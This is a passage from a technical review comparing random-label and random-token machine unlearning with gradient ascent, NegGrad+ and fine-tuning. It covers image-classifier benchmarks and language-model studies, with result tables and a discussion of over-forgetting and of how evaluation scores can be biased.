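SalUn's average gap is much smaller in both cases, mainly because its membership-attack score is closer to the retrained model's. Random labels made far too many forget images look unseen, and the mask largely corrected this. At 10%, SalUn helped retained performance only a little, raising test accuracy by about one point. At 50%, its retain accuracy was about five points lower than with plain random labels, and its test accuracy was about two points lower. Without the attack score, random labels would have been closer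 to the retrained model at 50%.

The mask barely changed the running time. Forgetting 10% of the images took 2.66 minutes with SalUn, 2.64 with plain random labels and 43.29 with retraining. Mask size is another setting to tune, and the experiments tried sizes that froze between 10% and 90% of the weights.

The mask made a clearer difference for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Here the equivalent of a wrong label is an image that doesn't match the text prompt. When plain random labelling made such a model forget airplanes, its pictures of other classes also got worse. SalUn avoided most of this damage. A random mask did not, and the model sometimes generated pure noise. The benefit therefore depended on which weights could change, not just how many.

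Tang and Khanna's method, Sharp MinMax, uses a similar mask. It trains the weights with the largest forget-set gradients on the forget set and uses SAM to train the remaining weights on the retain set. Training on the retain set can therefore update weights that SalUn would freeze.

### What remains of the random label

All four remedies still push the model strongly away from the true class at first, but they differ in what else they change. If the image to be forgotten shows a cat, Q-MUL moves the lost probability to the runner-up class, probably "dog". UGradSL pushes towards all the wrong classes equally, and DELETE divides the probability among them as the original model did. SalUn may still push the image towards an unrelated class such as "car", but it changes only half of the weights.

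Of the four methods, only SalUn still draws labels at random, so only SalUn should be called random labelling. Q-MUL and DELETE are better described as relabelling, since Q-MUL gives each example one new label and DELETE gives it a full list of probabilities. UGradSL is a form of gradient ascent that includes the average effect of random labels without drawing any.

All four still need early stopping when the forget set is scattered, because each keeps lowering the probability of the true class even for images that a retrained model would still recognise.

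## Comparison with gradient-based methods on image classifiers

Random-label unlearning usually does better than plain gradient ascent, but its ranking against NegGrad+ and retain-only fine-tuning varies between experiments. Published comparisons differ in what the model must forget and in how they score the result. Every method described so far also depends on its settings and on when it stops, so one method can come out ahead because it was tuned better.

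### Eighteen methods with equal tuning

Cadet and colleagues gave all 18 methods in their benchmark the same tuning effort, 300 trials each, and then ran the best settings on ten original models with different random starts. They used nine combinations of dataset and network. They trained both ResNet-18 and TinyViT, a small vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained ResNet-18 on UTKFace, which contains face photographs sorted into five age groups. The forget set was always a random tenth of the training images.

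The best settings were those with the lowest value of

(g_R + g_F + g_V)/3 + |2a − 1|,

where a is the accuracy of a membership inference attack, so the last term is zero when the attack does no better than chance. The other three terms are the gaps in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained one on the retain set, the forget set and a validation set of held-out images. Because this tuning relies on the retrained model, the benchmark measures what each method can achieve under ideal conditions, which may be better than what it achieves in practice.

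To compare the results, Cadet and colleagues calculated each model's deviation from the retrained model:

|R_u/R_r − 1| + |F_u/F_r − 1| + |T_u/T_r − 1|.

R, F and T are the retain, forget and test accuracies. The letter u marks the unlearned model, and r marks the retrained one. A deviation of zero means that the two models match on all three accuracies. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 were as follows.

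| Model or method | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Deviation | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% | 0 | 1 |
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | 0.85 | – |
| Random labels | 100% | 55% | 52% | 0.06 | 3.7 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 98% | 55% | 54% | 0.05 | 5.2 |
| NegGrad+ | 89% | 59% | 49% | 0.29 | 12.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 34% | 33% | 24% | 1.61 | 40.0 |

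Random labels reduced forget accuracy to the retrained model's level but also lowered test accuracy by three percentage points. Fine-tuning did equally well without using the forget set. NegGrad+ was more than three times as fast as random labels, but it forgot slightly less and reduced retained performance more.

Gradient ascent left the model further from the retrained one than the untouched original was. The tuning formula probably contributed. With test accuracy in place of validation accuracy, the formula gives about 0.62 for the original model and 0.50 for the one ruined by gradient ascent. The ruined model scores better because the attack term counts three times as much as each accuracy gap. An engineer who needed a working classifier would have chosen gentler settings or stopped earlier. Gradient ascent kept 91% retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST.

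To rank the methods overall, Cadet and colleagues divided the results for each combination into best, middle and worst groups, then counted how often each method was in the best group. Tied methods share a rank, so there are only 12 ranks for the 18 methods.

| Method | Rank by deviation | Times in best, middle and worst group | Rank by resistance to the attack | Times in best, middle and worst group |
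|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 1 | 8, 1, 0 | 3 | 6, 3, 0 |
| SalUn | 4 | 6, 3, 0 | 3 | 6, 3, 0 |
| Random labels | 5 | 5, 4, 0 | 4 | 6, 2, 1 |
| NegGrad+ | 5 | 5, 4, 0 | 5 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 11 | 0, 1, 7 | 10 | 0, 4, 4 |

Gradient ascent also failed to produce ten usable models in one of the nine combinations. Cadet and colleagues conclude that it is too weak a baseline and that new methods should be compared with a well-tuned NegGrad+ instead.

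Random labels and NegGrad+ tied overall, but their order differed between the two networks. Ranked by deviation, NegGrad+ was fourth and random labels seventh with ResNet-18, while random labels were second and NegGrad+ third with TinyViT. Random labels had a smaller deviation than NegGrad+ in five of the nine combinations, a larger one in three, and the same in one. Fine-tuning had a smaller deviation than random labels in seven of the nine, though often by only 0.01.

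Training on random labels didn't always make the model forget enough. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forget set was 96% before unlearning and 87% for a model retrained without that set. Random labels reduced the accuracy only to 93%, while NegGrad+ reduced it to 89%.

A method could also do well in this benchmark without using the forget set. One of the strongest methods, Convolution Transpose, swaps the rows and columns of the network's convolution filters and then trains on the retain set. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, its deviation was 0.07, about the same as that of random labels, and it ran 11.8 times faster than retraining.

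Some images were hard for most methods to unlearn. On CIFAR-100, Cadet and colleagues found forget-set images that the attack identified at all ten random starts for 13 of the 18 methods. Some of these may be false alarms, since the attack also flagged a tenth of the forget set for every retrained model. Still, the result suggests that the choice of images can matter as much as the choice of method.

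### Strongly and weakly memorised images

In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna tested this by choosing forget sets according to how strongly a model memorises the images. The memorisation score of an image is

Pr[correct if the image was in training] − Pr[correct if it was not].

If models classify an odd photograph of a cat correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 15% of the time when not, the photograph's score is 0.80. An ordinary cat photograph scores close to zero because models can learn to classify it from other cat photographs.

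Tang and Khanna trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each dataset they made three forget sets with high, medium and low memorisation scores, each containing about 5% of the training images. They combined the three accuracies into one score:

(1 − (R_r − R_u)) × (1 − (F_u − F_r)) × (1 − (T_r − T_u)).

A model that matches the retrained one scores 1, which the table shows as 100. The figures are for ordinary training, without the sharpness-aware optimiser that the paper mainly studies.

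| Dataset | Method | High memorisation | Medium | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Random labels | 68.5 | 84.4 | 72.4 | 75.1 |
| | NegGrad+ | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet | Random labels | 74.6 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 82.6 |
| | NegGrad+ | 78.8 | 84.2 | 88.5 | 83.8 |

Random labels scored slightly higher for moderately memorised images on both datasets. They scored lower for weakly memorised images and for highly memorised ones, where the gap was about ten points on CIFAR-100 and four on ImageNet. SalUn's mask, which had greatly improved random labels in its original experiments, did not change the CIFAR-100 average and lowered the ImageNet average to 70.6.

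The score rewards over-forgetting, which limits how far these numbers can be trusted. Suppose the retrained model classifies 55% of the forget set correctly. If an unlearned model classifies only 35% correctly and also loses five points of accuracy on each of the retain and test sets, its score is 0.95 × 1.20 × 0.95, or 1.08. This is higher than the retrained model's score of 1, even though the unlearned model is less accurate on all three sets. Earlier versions of the score used absolute differences, which would give this model 0.72. Tang and Khanna dropped them to avoid penalising methods that keep training on the retain set, which can exceed the retrained model's test accuracy.

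The potential reward for over-forgetting is largest for weakly memorised images. A retrained model still classifies most of those correctly, so an unlearned model's accuracy can fall far below the retrained model's. The retrained model usually misclassifies highly memorised images, so an unlearned model can't do much worse on them. Over-forgetting might therefore explain part of NegGrad+'s lead in the low-memorisation group, but it is unlikely to explain much of its lead in the high-memorisation group.

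That lead may arise because images with high memorisation scores are usually atypical, and the model may be less confident about them than about typical images, which would give gradient ascent a larger gradient. This would resolve the apparent conflict with the earlier argument that ascent neglects the images on which a model is most confident, while wrong labels push on all images almost equally. It is only a possible explanation, because the combined score doesn't separate poor forgetting from damage to retained performance.

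### Classes, subclasses and scattered images

Over-forgetting is easier to see when a study reports forget accuracy next to the retrained model's. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) does this for three kinds of forget set. It compares a new method that needs only the forget set with random labels (under the name "Amnesiac"), five epochs of fine-tuning on only the retained data and, on one network, SCRUB. It does not test gradient ascent or NegGrad+.

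The forget set was either a whole class, part of a class, or 100 random images from CIFAR-10. For part of a class, the experiments used a version of CIFAR-100 that groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones, so that babies, for example, belong to a class of people. The following forget accuracies are for a vision transformer, averaged over ten runs.

| Data to forget | Retrained model | Retain-only fine-tuning | Random labels |
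|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, as a whole class | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Rockets, within a broader class | 22.3% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Babies, within a broader class | 93.2% | 85.4% | 38.8% |
| Sea, within a broader class | 95.1% | 89.2% | 21.4% |
| 100 random images | 98.8% | 97.2% | 73.5% |

Random-label unlearning matches the retrained model when a whole class is deleted and over-forgets in every other case. A model retrained without the baby photographs still recognises babies as people because it learned from the remaining photographs of people. Random-label unlearning makes the model misclassify most of the babies, which the deletion request does not require.

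The same problem appears with the hundred random images on VGG11, an older convolutional network. The original model classified 92.0% of them correctly and the retrained model 91.0%, so unlearning should have lowered accuracy by about one point. Random labels lowered it by 41 points. With SCRUB, accuracy on these images was 92.7%, which is close to the retrained model's but also to the original's, so SCRUB may have changed very little.

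The membership attack results are also a sign of over-forgetting rather than better privacy. The attack classified 91.8% of the hundred images as training data for the retrained transformer, but only 10.4% after random-label unlearning.

By contrast, relabelling a hundred images had no visible effect in Golatkar and colleagues' original experiment. So the same method can make a model forget nothing or far too much with forget sets of the same size, depending on the network and the settings.

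Training on random labels preserved the rest of the model well. After the transformer forgot the rocket class this way, its accuracy on test images from the other classes was 87.9%, compared with 80.8% after fine-tuning and 90.1% after retraining. In this study, random labels were clearly better than fine-tuning for removing a whole class.

### Removing mislabelled images

The choice of method changes again when the aim is to repair a classifier that was trained on wrong labels. De Santana and Cordeiro judged methods only by test accuracy and running time, and did not tune the settings for each test.

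Their largest test used Food-101N, a collection of 310,009 food photographs, about a fifth of them mislabelled. They ran each method once.

| Model or method | Test accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% | – |
| Retrained | 74.2% | 422 |
| Random labels | 73.1% | 41 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 72.8% | 36 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.2% | 9 |

Random labels and fine-tuning each recovered more than half of the accuracy that retraining did, in about a tenth of the time. The difference between the two is too small to mean much after a single run. Gradient ascent was by far the fastest but left accuracy almost unchanged, probably because de Santana and Cordeiro gave it a very low learning rate.

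On CIFAR-100, the results depended on the pattern of labelling errors. When the errors depended on what was in the picture, as when an annotator mistakes a wolf-like dog for a wolf, random labels beat fine-tuning at all four error rates, by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points. De Santana and Cordeiro suggest that relabelling is better at disrupting systematic mistakes that have become part of the model's representation. But the results varied considerably between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

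When errors were random and affected 80% of the images, fine-tuning reached 36.5% test accuracy, while random-label unlearning reached only 32.1%. The size of the forget set may explain the gap. There were about four relabelled images for every retained one, so pooling the two sets gives the retain loss a relative weight λ of only 0.25, and most of the training signal comes from random labels.

De Santana and Cordeiro tested unlearning in a case where removing the data lowered accuracy. They replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images that had arbitrary CIFAR-10 labels. The original model still reached 95.1% test accuracy, and retraining without the CIFAR-100 images lowered it to 93.8%. Accuracy was 95.0% after gradient ascent, 93.3% after fine-tuning and 90.5% after random-label unlearning. Gradient ascent scored highest because it changed the model least, so test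 accuracy alone can favour a method that forgets nothing.

### Why the rankings differ

The ranking of random labels and NegGrad+ can change even within one study. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) used both as baselines for a small vision transformer in *Models Designed to Forget*. They removed a random 10% or 2% of CIFAR-10 or DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 skin-disease images. They scored each method by averaging its differences from a retrained model in test accuracy, retain accuracy, forget accuracy and the result of a membership attack, so lower scores are better.

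| Method | DermaMNIST, 10% | DermaMNIST, 2% | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 2.93 | 5.44 | 2.89 | 2.45 |
| NegGrad+ | 4.87 | 1.61 | 2.71 | 3.05 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 9.71 | 8.22 | 4.09 | 3.52 |

Each of the first two methods comes closer to retraining than the other in two of the four tests. On CIFAR-10 the difference between them is small, given the variation between runs. On DermaMNIST, random labels come closer to retraining when the model has to forget 10% of the images, but are clearly further from it when the model has to forget 2%.

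Over-forgetting accounts for much of the poor result at 2%. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 69.8%, compared with 75.7% for the retrained model. Laguna and colleagues measured the attack by how often it gives a forget-set image a higher membership score than an unseen image, which would be 50% by chance. Random labels gave 36.6%, so the forgotten images usually scored lower than unseen ones. NegGrad+ gave 48.6%.

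Retain-only fine-tuning comes last of the three in all four tests, although it ranked first by deviation in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues. Hyperparameter tuning is a likely reason. Fine-tuning makes a model forget only if the learning rate is high enough, and the run long enough, to move the model away from what it has memorised, and Cadet and colleagues searched for such settings. Laguna and colleagues also used a different attack, which compared the model's confidence on each image with reference values from 64 additional models and can reveal traces that a simpler attack misses. After fine-tuning on DermaMNIST, their attack figure was still 64% at the 10% forget rate.

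Two scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. When Foster and colleagues tested unlearning on images of babies, random labels left 93.3% accuracy on the remaining data and 38.8% on the babies. Fine-tuning left 87.6% and 85.4%, and retraining gave 94.5% and 93.2%. The table shows two scores calculated from these figures. One is Tang and Khanna's score without the factor for retained training images, for which Foster and colleagues reported no figure. The other uses absolute differences.

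| Method | Score that rewards over-forgetting | Score with absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1.53 | 0.45 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Random labels do much better than gradient-based methods on the first score but much worse on the second. The second score is the better measure if the aim is to match a retrained model. The first would suit a request to stop the model from recognising the babies at all, even if it could infer what they are from images of other people.

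How the original model was trained also matters. With ordinary training, NegGrad+ beat random labels on CIFAR-100 by 81.8 to 75.1 in Tang and Khanna's average score. When they trained the original model with sharpness-aware minimisation but kept the same ordinary unlearning steps, random labels were slightly ahead, by 73.5 to 72.8. Most of the change came from NegGrad+, whose score fell by nine points. A ranking on one original model may therefore not carry over to another with the same architecture and data.

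### Faster than retraining

Cadet and colleagues timed every method on the same type of hardware, and random-label unlearning was faster than retraining in all nine combinations they tested. The table shows each method's speedup over retraining.

| Dataset and network | Random labels | Retain-only fine-tuning | NegGrad+ | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 34 |
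| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 24.9 | 4.3 | 3.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 12.9 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 12.1 | 40 |
| UTKFace, ResNet-18 | 12.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 235 |
| MNIST, TinyViT | 16.4 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 391 |
| FashionMNIST, TinyViT | 9.4 | 5.1 | 13.7 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyViT | 8.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 515 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyViT | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 92 |

Random-label unlearning has a median speed-up of 8.6 over retraining. The speed-up is lowest for the widely used combination of CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18, the only combination that would have exceeded the unlearning competition's limit of one fifth of retraining time.

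A high speed-up can also mean that the method did too little. Random-label unlearning had its highest speed-up on FashionMNIST with ResNet-18, but it reduced forget accuracy there only from 100% to 97%. The retrained model scored 93%, so the method achieved less than half of the necessary forgetting.

Foster and colleagues report times in seconds for forgetting the rocket class of CIFAR-100. These show how much the result depends on which steps are included in the timing.

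| Network | Original model | Retraining | Retain-only fine-tuning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 75 | 1,100 | 103 | 100 |
| Vision transformer | 470 | 1,940 | 1,405 | 1,030 |

The original model requires no unlearning, so its time probably reflects fixed work such as loading and evaluation. With that work included, unlearning with random labels is 11 times faster than retraining on VGG11 and 1.9 times faster on the transformer. Excluding it raises these figures to about 41 and 2.6.

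Unlearning can also be fast without any training at the time of the request, if engineers prepare for deletion when they build the model. Laguna and colleagues proposed a method that stores a learned entry for each training image in a memory outside the network. To forget an image, an engineer deletes its entry, which takes almost no time. On CIFAR-10, the fastest of the methods they compared it with needed 106 seconds. In all four tests, their method also came closer to its own retrained model than random labels or NegGrad+ came to theirs. But unlike random labels, it can't be used on an existing model that has no such memory.

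### Faster than other unlearning methods

In the eight combinations where gradient ascent produced usable models, it took between a sixtieth and a quarter of the time that random-label unlearning did. But in all eight, its models deviated more from the retrained model than the random-label models did, so its speed is of little use without better control over the damage.

Random labels took less time than NegGrad+ in six of the nine combinations and less than fine-tuning in seven, although one of those seven was practically a tie. Both of these comparison methods use the retain set. The times probably differ because the search chose different numbers of epochs and other settings for each method. The tuning formula ignored running time, so another search could produce a different order. Shorter epochs do not explain the differences, because an epoch with random labels covers both the retain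 set and the forget set. When the forget set is one tenth of the training data, such an epoch processes about 11% more images than an epoch of fine-tuning.

For a fixed number of epochs, fine-tuning is faster than random-label unlearning when the forget set is large, because it processes only the retain set, which is then small. When de Santana and Cordeiro ran both methods for ten epochs on CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels wrong, fine-tuning took a quarter of a minute and random-label unlearning took a minute.

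### Fewer steps to lower forget accuracy

Random labels are clearly faster than retain-only fine-tuning at lowering forget accuracy when the model must forget a whole class. Graves and colleagues found this on CIFAR-100, and Foster and colleagues got a similar result when they had VGG11 forget one person in a set of 105 celebrities' faces. Five epochs of fine-tuning took 85 seconds and left forget accuracy at 36.9%, while random labels brought it to zero in 82 seconds. Accuracy on the other faces was also higher with random labels, at 99.7% compared with 97.6%.

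These studies include no comparable measurement against gradient ascent. Cadet and colleagues timed complete runs with tuned settings, and de Santana and Cordeiro gave ascent a far lower learning rate. The claim that random labels need fewer steps than ascent is therefore supported mainly by the gradient calculations, which apply to well-memorised images at equal learning rates.

When the images to be forgotten are scattered through the dataset, a quick fall in accuracy on them is often a fault. For example, training on random labels made both networks over-forget a hundred randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images.

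## Random answers in language-model unlearning

A language model also chooses among classes, but it does so for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The true label is the token that comes next, so an answer of 50 tokens has 50 labels. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each label has 32,000 possible values, compared with ten in CIFAR-10.

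There are two ways to randomise the labels in language-model unlearning. One is to draw a separate token from the whole vocabulary at every position, which is the direct equivalent of random labelling. The other is to pair the question with a complete, fluent answer that has nothing to do with it. Papers call both methods "random", but they affect the model's grammar very differently.

### Random tokens and fluent answers

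Suppose a model has to forget the answer "He was a baker in Oslo" to a question about a writer's father, and each word is one token.

| Text after the question | True next token | Random token |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | He | copper |
| He | was | seven |
| He was | a | under |
| He was a | baker | Tuesday |
| He was a baker | in | although |
| He was a baker in | Oslo | green |

Only "baker" and "Oslo" give information about the father. The model predicts "a" after "He was" because it has learned English, and a retrained model would do the same. Training on random tokens pushes the model away from all six predictions, and the parameters that produce "He was a" here also produce it in other texts.

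The fluent answer "Water boils at 100 degrees" avoids most of this damage because the model predicts each word after the first from text that includes the earlier words of the same answer. Suppose the model gives "Water" a probability of 0.0001 after the question about the father, and gives each later word a probability of 0.5. The loss is 9.2 for "Water" and 0.7 for each later word. Only the first word conflicts strongly with what the model has learned, and the later words train it on ordinary English.

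However, training on the fluent answer never includes the text "He was a", so it doesn't directly lower the probability that "baker" comes next. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) observed this with refusals in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, where training a model to answer "I don't know" had little effect on the probability of the original answers.

Neither kind of target matches what a retrained model does. Yuan and colleagues took a model trained without the forget set and asked it questions about fictional authors. It described one author's father as a makeup artist and the mother as a research scientist, but in the omitted data the father was a civil engineer and the mother was unemployed. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 74% of the answers to forget-set questions to be fabrications of this sort. A model that forgets correctly in this setting should therefore give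 fluent, relevant answers that are often wrong.

### A three-part loss for harmful answers

Yao and colleagues used fluent answers in their 2023 study, one of the first on unlearning in language models. Each training step is

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_forget − ε₂∇L_random − ε₃∇L_normal,

where the three ε values set the weights. L_forget is minus the loss on the unwanted answer, so this part is gradient ascent. L_random is the average loss on unrelated answers to the same prompt. L_normal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's on ordinary text, and it holds the rest of the model in place. Their first-order argument for the random answers concerned steps on which the ascent gradient is small.

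They wanted models to stop producing harmful answers, whether or not a retrained model would produce them, so over-forgetting was not a concern. The harmful questions and answers came from a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and the ordinary ones from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The models were OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B, two older models from Meta, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The loss was a poor measure of progress. With gradient ascent alone, the loss on the harmful answers passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model kept giving harmful replies until about 1,000 batches.

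In the table, diversity is the share of distinct tokens in replies to harmful prompts. Utility is another model's rating of the replies to ordinary questions, and similarity compares those replies with the original model's. Higher is better for all three. Both unlearning rows include L_normal.

| Model | Method | Harmful replies | Diversity | Utility | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Original | 47% | 0.787 | −3.60 | −0.78 |
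| | Ascent | 1% | 0.118 | −3.84 | −1.03 |
| | Ascent and random answers | 6% | 0.832 | −2.98 | −0.94 |
| OPT-2.7B | Original | 52.5% | 0.823 | −3.61 | −0.83 |
| | Ascent | 1.5% | 0.206 | −3.28 | −1.00 |
| | Ascent and random answers | 3% | 0.275 | −2.96 | −1.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 54% | 0.355 | −3.34 | −0.42 |
| | Ascent | 2% | 0.953 | −4.25 | −0.69 |
| | Ascent and random answers | 1% | 0.240 | −3.44 | −1.32 |

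On OPT-1.3B, random answers made the text varied again but led to a few more harmful replies. On Llama 2, they made the text less varied. Utility improved on all three models, which Yao and colleagues attribute to practice in writing grammatical sentences. On the two larger models, however, the replies were rated higher but were less similar to the original model's.

The utility gain is also uncertain. On OPT-1.3B, the model trained with random answers scored 0.6 higher than the untouched original, which Yao and colleagues attributed to chance in sampling the replies. If chance can produce a gap of 0.6, the gap of 0.86 between the two unlearned models is weak evidence of a real gain. The random answers can also come from the ordinary dataset, in which case the model was trained on text in the style of the test.

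In a second experiment, the models had to forget a Harry Potter book, and the pattern reversed. Random answers raised similarity and slightly lowered utility on all three models. With or without random answers, the models leaked the book's text in at most 1% of attempts, mostly by repeating a single character.

Yao and colleagues report that unlearning took 2% of the computing time of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train models to behave acceptably. This figure doesn't show how unlearning compares with retraining. Every version they tested also included gradient ascent, so the experiments can't show the effect of random answers alone.

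### Random tokens without gradient ascent

Three later studies trained on random tokens and nothing else. One was *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, by Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024), a different group. They used Yi-6B, a model trained on 3 trillion tokens, whose developers supplied samples of the training data. Retraining such a model was infeasible, so they used its results on newer, unseen documents as a stand-in for those of a retrained model. They tuned each method's learning rate to bring perplexity on the forget set close to that stand-in. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, or roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between.

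The forget sets were 2,000 files of program code, 100 books and 500 research papers. The research papers were a weak test because perplexity was almost the same on them as on unseen papers (3.65 against 3.69). The table below gives the results for code and books. Its attack column is the percent chance that a membership attack ranks a forgotten passage above an unseen one, where 50 is no better than guessing.

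| Method | Code: perplexity | Code: attack | Books: perplexity | Books: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.40 | 81.9 | 7.62 | 74.0 |
| Stand-in for retraining | 3.42 | – | 10.11 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 3.53 | 74.3 | 9.64 | 58.5 |
| Random tokens | 3.12 | 80.6 | 10.19 | 63.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 3.45 | 76.8 | 10.27 | 56.4 |

Training on random tokens hid membership less well than ascent did in both cases, even on books, where it raised perplexity more. It also did more damage elsewhere. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the original model solved 27. It solved 24 after ascent on the code files, 18 after training on random tokens, and only 4 after NegGrad+, even though NegGrad+ used similar code as the data to keep. A retain term therefore doesn't always protect a related skill.

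The damage was far greater in *To Forget or Not?*, where Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can forget some facts about a person and keep others. They invented authors and trained models on their details. The models then had to forget each author's parents, email address and home address but keep the author's name, genre, birth details and awards. The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows.

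| Method | Private facts forgotten | Public facts kept | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 100% | 44.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.6% | 2.5% | 30.3 |
| Random tokens | 99.0% | 1.3% | 26.1 |
| Most likely wrong token | 46.2% | 55.8% | 44.2 |
| NegGrad+ | 90.4% | 66.0% | 41.5 |

Training on random tokens erased almost everything about the authors, as ascent did. It also reduced the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, from 45% to 25%, which is what guessing gives. The ranking of the two methods varied, though. When Llama 2 was trained to forget protected material about 30 books, its general average was 33.7 after random tokens and 31.0 after ascent.

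The method in the fourth row of the table trains the model on its second most likely token, which is the text version of relabelling an image with its runner-up class. The model kept its general abilities because the second most likely token usually fits the grammar, but it forgot less than half of what it should have.

### Equal computation on emails

In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) limited the computation each method could use. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Llama 2 7B on emails from the Enron Corporation, then used each method to unlearn 1% of the emails. They allowed up to ten passes over the forget set for random tokens and ascent, but only five for NegGrad+, because each of its passes also uses an equal number of emails from the retain set. They stopped a run early if perplexity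 on the training data rose by more than one point.

The score below is the membership attack's success against the unlearned model minus its success against a retrained model, divided by its success against the retrained model. Zero is ideal. A positive score means too little forgetting, and a negative one means too much. "Rare" emails contain telephone numbers with the least common area codes.

| Method | GPT-2, random emails | GPT-2, rare | Llama 2, random emails | Llama 2, rare |
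|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.190 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.172 |
| Random tokens | 0.118 | 0.210 | −0.242 | −0.055 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.127 | −0.562 | −0.464 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.183 | 0.327 | −0.074 | −0.040 |

On GPT-2, gradient ascent caused the most forgetting, random tokens caused less, and NegGrad+ caused hardly any. On Llama 2, gradient ascent caused far too much forgetting, and random tokens also caused too much, but less than ascent. NegGrad+ came closest to retraining in both Llama 2 columns. In a third test, Wei and colleagues inserted a rare area code into ordinary emails, and random tokens came closer to retraining, at −0.084 against −0.184.

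The rare emails leaked more than ordinary ones before unlearning, and on GPT-2 they still did afterwards. A company that tests its method only on randomly chosen deletions would therefore underestimate the risk to people whose data are unusual. Wei and colleagues also found that training on random tokens and gradient ascent were both unstable. Two passes over the forget set could ruin the model, and the results depended heavily on the size of the set. They preferred Langevin unlearning, which trains with added noise.

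### What carries over from image classifiers

Training on random labels pushes a model toward giving all tokens equal probability. At that point perplexity equals the vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for Llama 2. After random-token training, Tian and colleagues measured a perplexity on the private facts of about 10,000 for Llama 2 and about 100,000 for Qwen-1.5, whose vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. After gradient ascent, which has no such limit, perplexity exceeded 10 billion on both models.

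That stopping point is much less useful for text. With ten classes, the true class keeps a probability of 10%, but with 32,000 tokens, the true token keeps only 0.003%. A model retrained without the forgotten data would still predict most of its tokens correctly. Yi-6B correctly predicted 80.7% of the tokens in the code to be forgotten and 72.9% of those in unseen code, so unlearning needed to lower its accuracy by only about eight points. This is a more extreme version of the case of scattered images.

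The even push on memorised examples also carries over to language models, but it is a drawback there. Training on random tokens most strongly affects the predictions the model is most confident about, which in text are often about grammar. It has little effect on tokens to which the model gave low probability.

This may explain why random tokens did poorly against Min-K%, the membership attack used on Yi-6B. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens in a passage, because a model trained on the passage gives even those a higher probability than it otherwise would. The GPT-2 results fit this explanation. On randomly chosen emails, random tokens cut the leakage score by 38% when the attack used the loss on all tokens, but by only 14% with Min-K%. Ascent cut the score by about half with both attacks.

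Random labels took longer than gradient ascent on image classifiers, largely because training with them included the retain set, but this difference doesn't hold for language models. Yao, Chien and colleagues estimate that, without the retain set, both methods take the same amount of computation, about 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to forget 2,000 passages of 4,096 tokens. NegGrad+ takes twice as many operations, and retraining Yi-6B would take about 370,000 times as many. In tests by Tian and colleagues, a training step took 3.6 seconds with random tokens and 3.8 with ascent.

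The near-tie with NegGrad+ on images doesn't carry over to language models either. However, all three language-model studies included data to keep when training with NegGrad+ but not when training on random tokens, so NegGrad+'s better retention may come from that data rather than from gradient ascent.

### Random targets with a retain loss

Yuan and colleagues come closest to a fair test. Their method trains the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens, as random tokens do on average, and adds ordinary training on the data to keep. It minimises KL(q‖u), where q is the model's prediction and u gives every token the same probability, so it doesn't need to draw random tokens. The gradient of this form of the divergence starts smaller. If the true token has a probability of 0.99 and the rest is spread evenly over 32,000 tokens, the initial gradient on the true token's logit is 0.15,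 compared with 0.99 for random tokens.

They had Llama 3 8B, a later model from Meta, forget 20 real people. Below, utility is a combined score on questions about other people, and forgetting is a combined score on questions about those 20.

| Method, each with a loss on data to keep | Utility | Forgetting | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent (NegGrad+) | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
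| Equal probabilities | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Random refusals | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
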